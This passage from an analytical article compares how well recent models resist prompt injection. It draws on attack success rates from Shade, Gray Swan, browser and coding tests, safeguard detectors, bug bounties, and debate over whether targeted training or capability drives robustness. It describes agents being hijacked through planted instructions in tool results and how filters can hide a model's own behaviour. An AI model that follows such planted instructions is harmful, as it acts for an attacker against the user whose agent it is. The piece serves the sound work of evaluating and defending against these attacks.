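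The same problem affects the earlier Shade results. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 and 99% of those sent to Fable 5, so the two Fable models' almost identical rates, 9.26% and 9.70%, mostly reflect Opus 4.8's behavior. In the browser test, other models answered in about 16% of attempts on Fable 5.1 but accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Fable 5.1 handled roughly 920 attempts itself, and eight of those attacks succeeded, or about 0.9%.

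Fable 5.1's ASR in coding may be above zero, because the attacks that the filter let through were the ones that looked least like hacking. Those attacks may have been weaker or had milder goals, and the diverted ones might have succeeded against Fable 5.1. Still, Opus 5 and Fable 5 also had filters of this kind, and attacks succeeded against those models themselves. This suggests that Fable 5.1 is more robust, though the filters may not have let through the same mix of attacks each time.

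The combined figure is the relevant one for users, because an attacker who hijacks Opus 4.8 inside a Fable 5.1 session has still hijacked the user's agent. Fable 5.1's own answers matter more for judging whether newer models are better at tracking where instructions come from.

Some requests in the Gray Swan benchmark also went to the older model, but attacks succeeded about equally often against both models, in one of 1,653 runs on the older model (0.06%) and four of 5,471 on Fable 5.1 (0.07%). Tests with Shade, which is stronger, showed a very large difference between the same two models. Most of the benchmark runs sent to the older model were coding scenarios, where attacks rarely succeeded anyway, so part of the explanation is that the benchmark's coding attacks were too weak to reveal a difference.

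### What safeguards add

Anthropic runs detectors that inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. In coding, the detectors lowered the stronger Shade's attack success rate from 90.93% to 18.21% on Opus 5 and from 56.87% to 12.80% on Fable 5.1, but only from 19.47% to 15.76% on Sonnet 5. This almost eliminated Sonnet 5's large advantage over Opus 5. The detectors seem to catch many of the attacks that would have worked on Opus 5 but few of those that work on Sonnet 5.

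In the browser, Anthropic adds a second layer that blocks dangerous tool calls. With both layers on, attacks failed against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in all 110 environments, and succeeded in one against Fable 5. Anthropic's safeguards also reduced the ASR per attempt in the browser for an older model, Opus 4.8, from 31.5% to 0.5%. *The Decoder* reported in July that Opus 5 had an ASR of zero in 129 browser scenarios, but that test used Anthropic's own software, which made it less demanding of the model than a test without protection.

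These layers improve security without making the model better at source tracking. They can also make it hard to tell why an attack failed. In tests by the security company Reco, Fable 5 returned an empty response in 52% of prompt-injection cases. Opus 4.8 gave empty responses in only 1% of all Reco's tests and usually explained what was wrong with the planted text. Reco interprets the empty responses as filtering. If so, about half of Fable 5's prompt-injection cases provide little evidence of whether the model itself would have followed the instruction.

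### Bug bounties and live challenges

Bug bounties pay outsiders for attacks that work, which gives people with fresh ideas a reason to keep testing a model. Anthropic includes a live bug bounty across several settings among the adaptive tests in one of its system cards. Bug bounties are good at finding new attacks but poor at measuring trends unless they also record failed attempts. Twenty valid reports could come from 200 attempts or from 200,000, and a fall in reports might mean that the model had improved or that the best attackers had moved to another programme.

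Irarrázaval's public email challenge was not a developer's bounty, but it did count failures. None of its 6,000 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6. Willison saw the result as consistent with other signs that developers' training against injection has made attacks much harder. But in a browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded against the same model in 80.4% of environments. That test gave attackers many different situations instead of a single one with explicit rules.

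### What produced the improvement

Recent flagship models resist prompt injection much better than those of a year earlier. Newer models often do better than older ones on the same attacks, so ageing attacks can't explain all of the improvement, but they do exaggerate it. The browser results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview rose sharply when Anthropic changed its tests, and so did the benchmark scores for Opus 5 and Fable 5. A newer model also has an advantage when the attacks were developed in contests or searches against its predecessors, because those attacks target the older models' weaknesses.

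Greater capability probably improves robustness in some cases. Mythos Preview was far more capable than the models before it, and far more robust in every setting tested. But capability is a poor predictor of how recent models rank on robustness. Anthropic considers Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, yet Opus 5 had the lower ASR on the Gray Swan benchmark, in computer use and in the browser. Sonnet 5 resisted the stronger Shade better than either. Among the GPT-5.6 models, the flagship had the highest ASR. These reversals would probably be rarer if general ability were the main cause of robustness.

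Targeted training is more likely to be the main cause of the models' own improvement. OpenAI found that its earlier models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red, trained GPT-5.6 against it, and measured much greater robustness. OpenAI scaled up the same approach for Astra, which made large gains against GPT-Red's attacks and smaller ones against Gray Swan's, as one would expect from training that generalises only partly. Astra also differs from GPT-5.6 in its pretraining data and general ability, so this is not a controlled experiment. Dividing the improvement between the two causes would require a version of the same model that lacks only the injection training, and the companies have not published one.

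Better capability may also make targeted training more effective. A model that understands a complicated task can learn from examples why a planted step doesn't belong in it, whereas a weaker model might learn only to avoid certain phrases. The results in the system cards are consistent with this explanation but can't be used to test it, because they cover only finished models.

The results count against a simple version of the obedience hypothesis, in which each more capable generation is easier to hijack. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all train their models against injection, so the results don't refute a version in which more capable models are easier to hijack unless they have specific defences. They also don't show what would happen if a developer improved instruction following and stopped training against injection.

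Developers benefit from favorable figures because companies are more likely to give an agent access to email and payments if they believe it is secure. Developers also decide which tests to run, when to retire them and which results to put in the summary. The summary of the Fable 5.1 system card highlights the model's record score on the Gray Swan benchmark, while the 56.87% figure appears in a later section. OpenAI's summary likewise calls Astra significantly more robust without giving the 8.5% figure.

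The same documents also contain information unfavorable to the developers, including the 90.93% for Opus 5 and the admission that earlier comparisons used the wrong thinking setting. Gray Swan's involvement provides a partial check, but Gray Swan works with the developers it evaluates, and the browser environments are Anthropic's own. The most credible results are therefore comparisons that go against a developer's interest, such as Sonnet 5 outperforming a more expensive model, and improvements that appear on both the developer's test and an outside one, as Astra's did.
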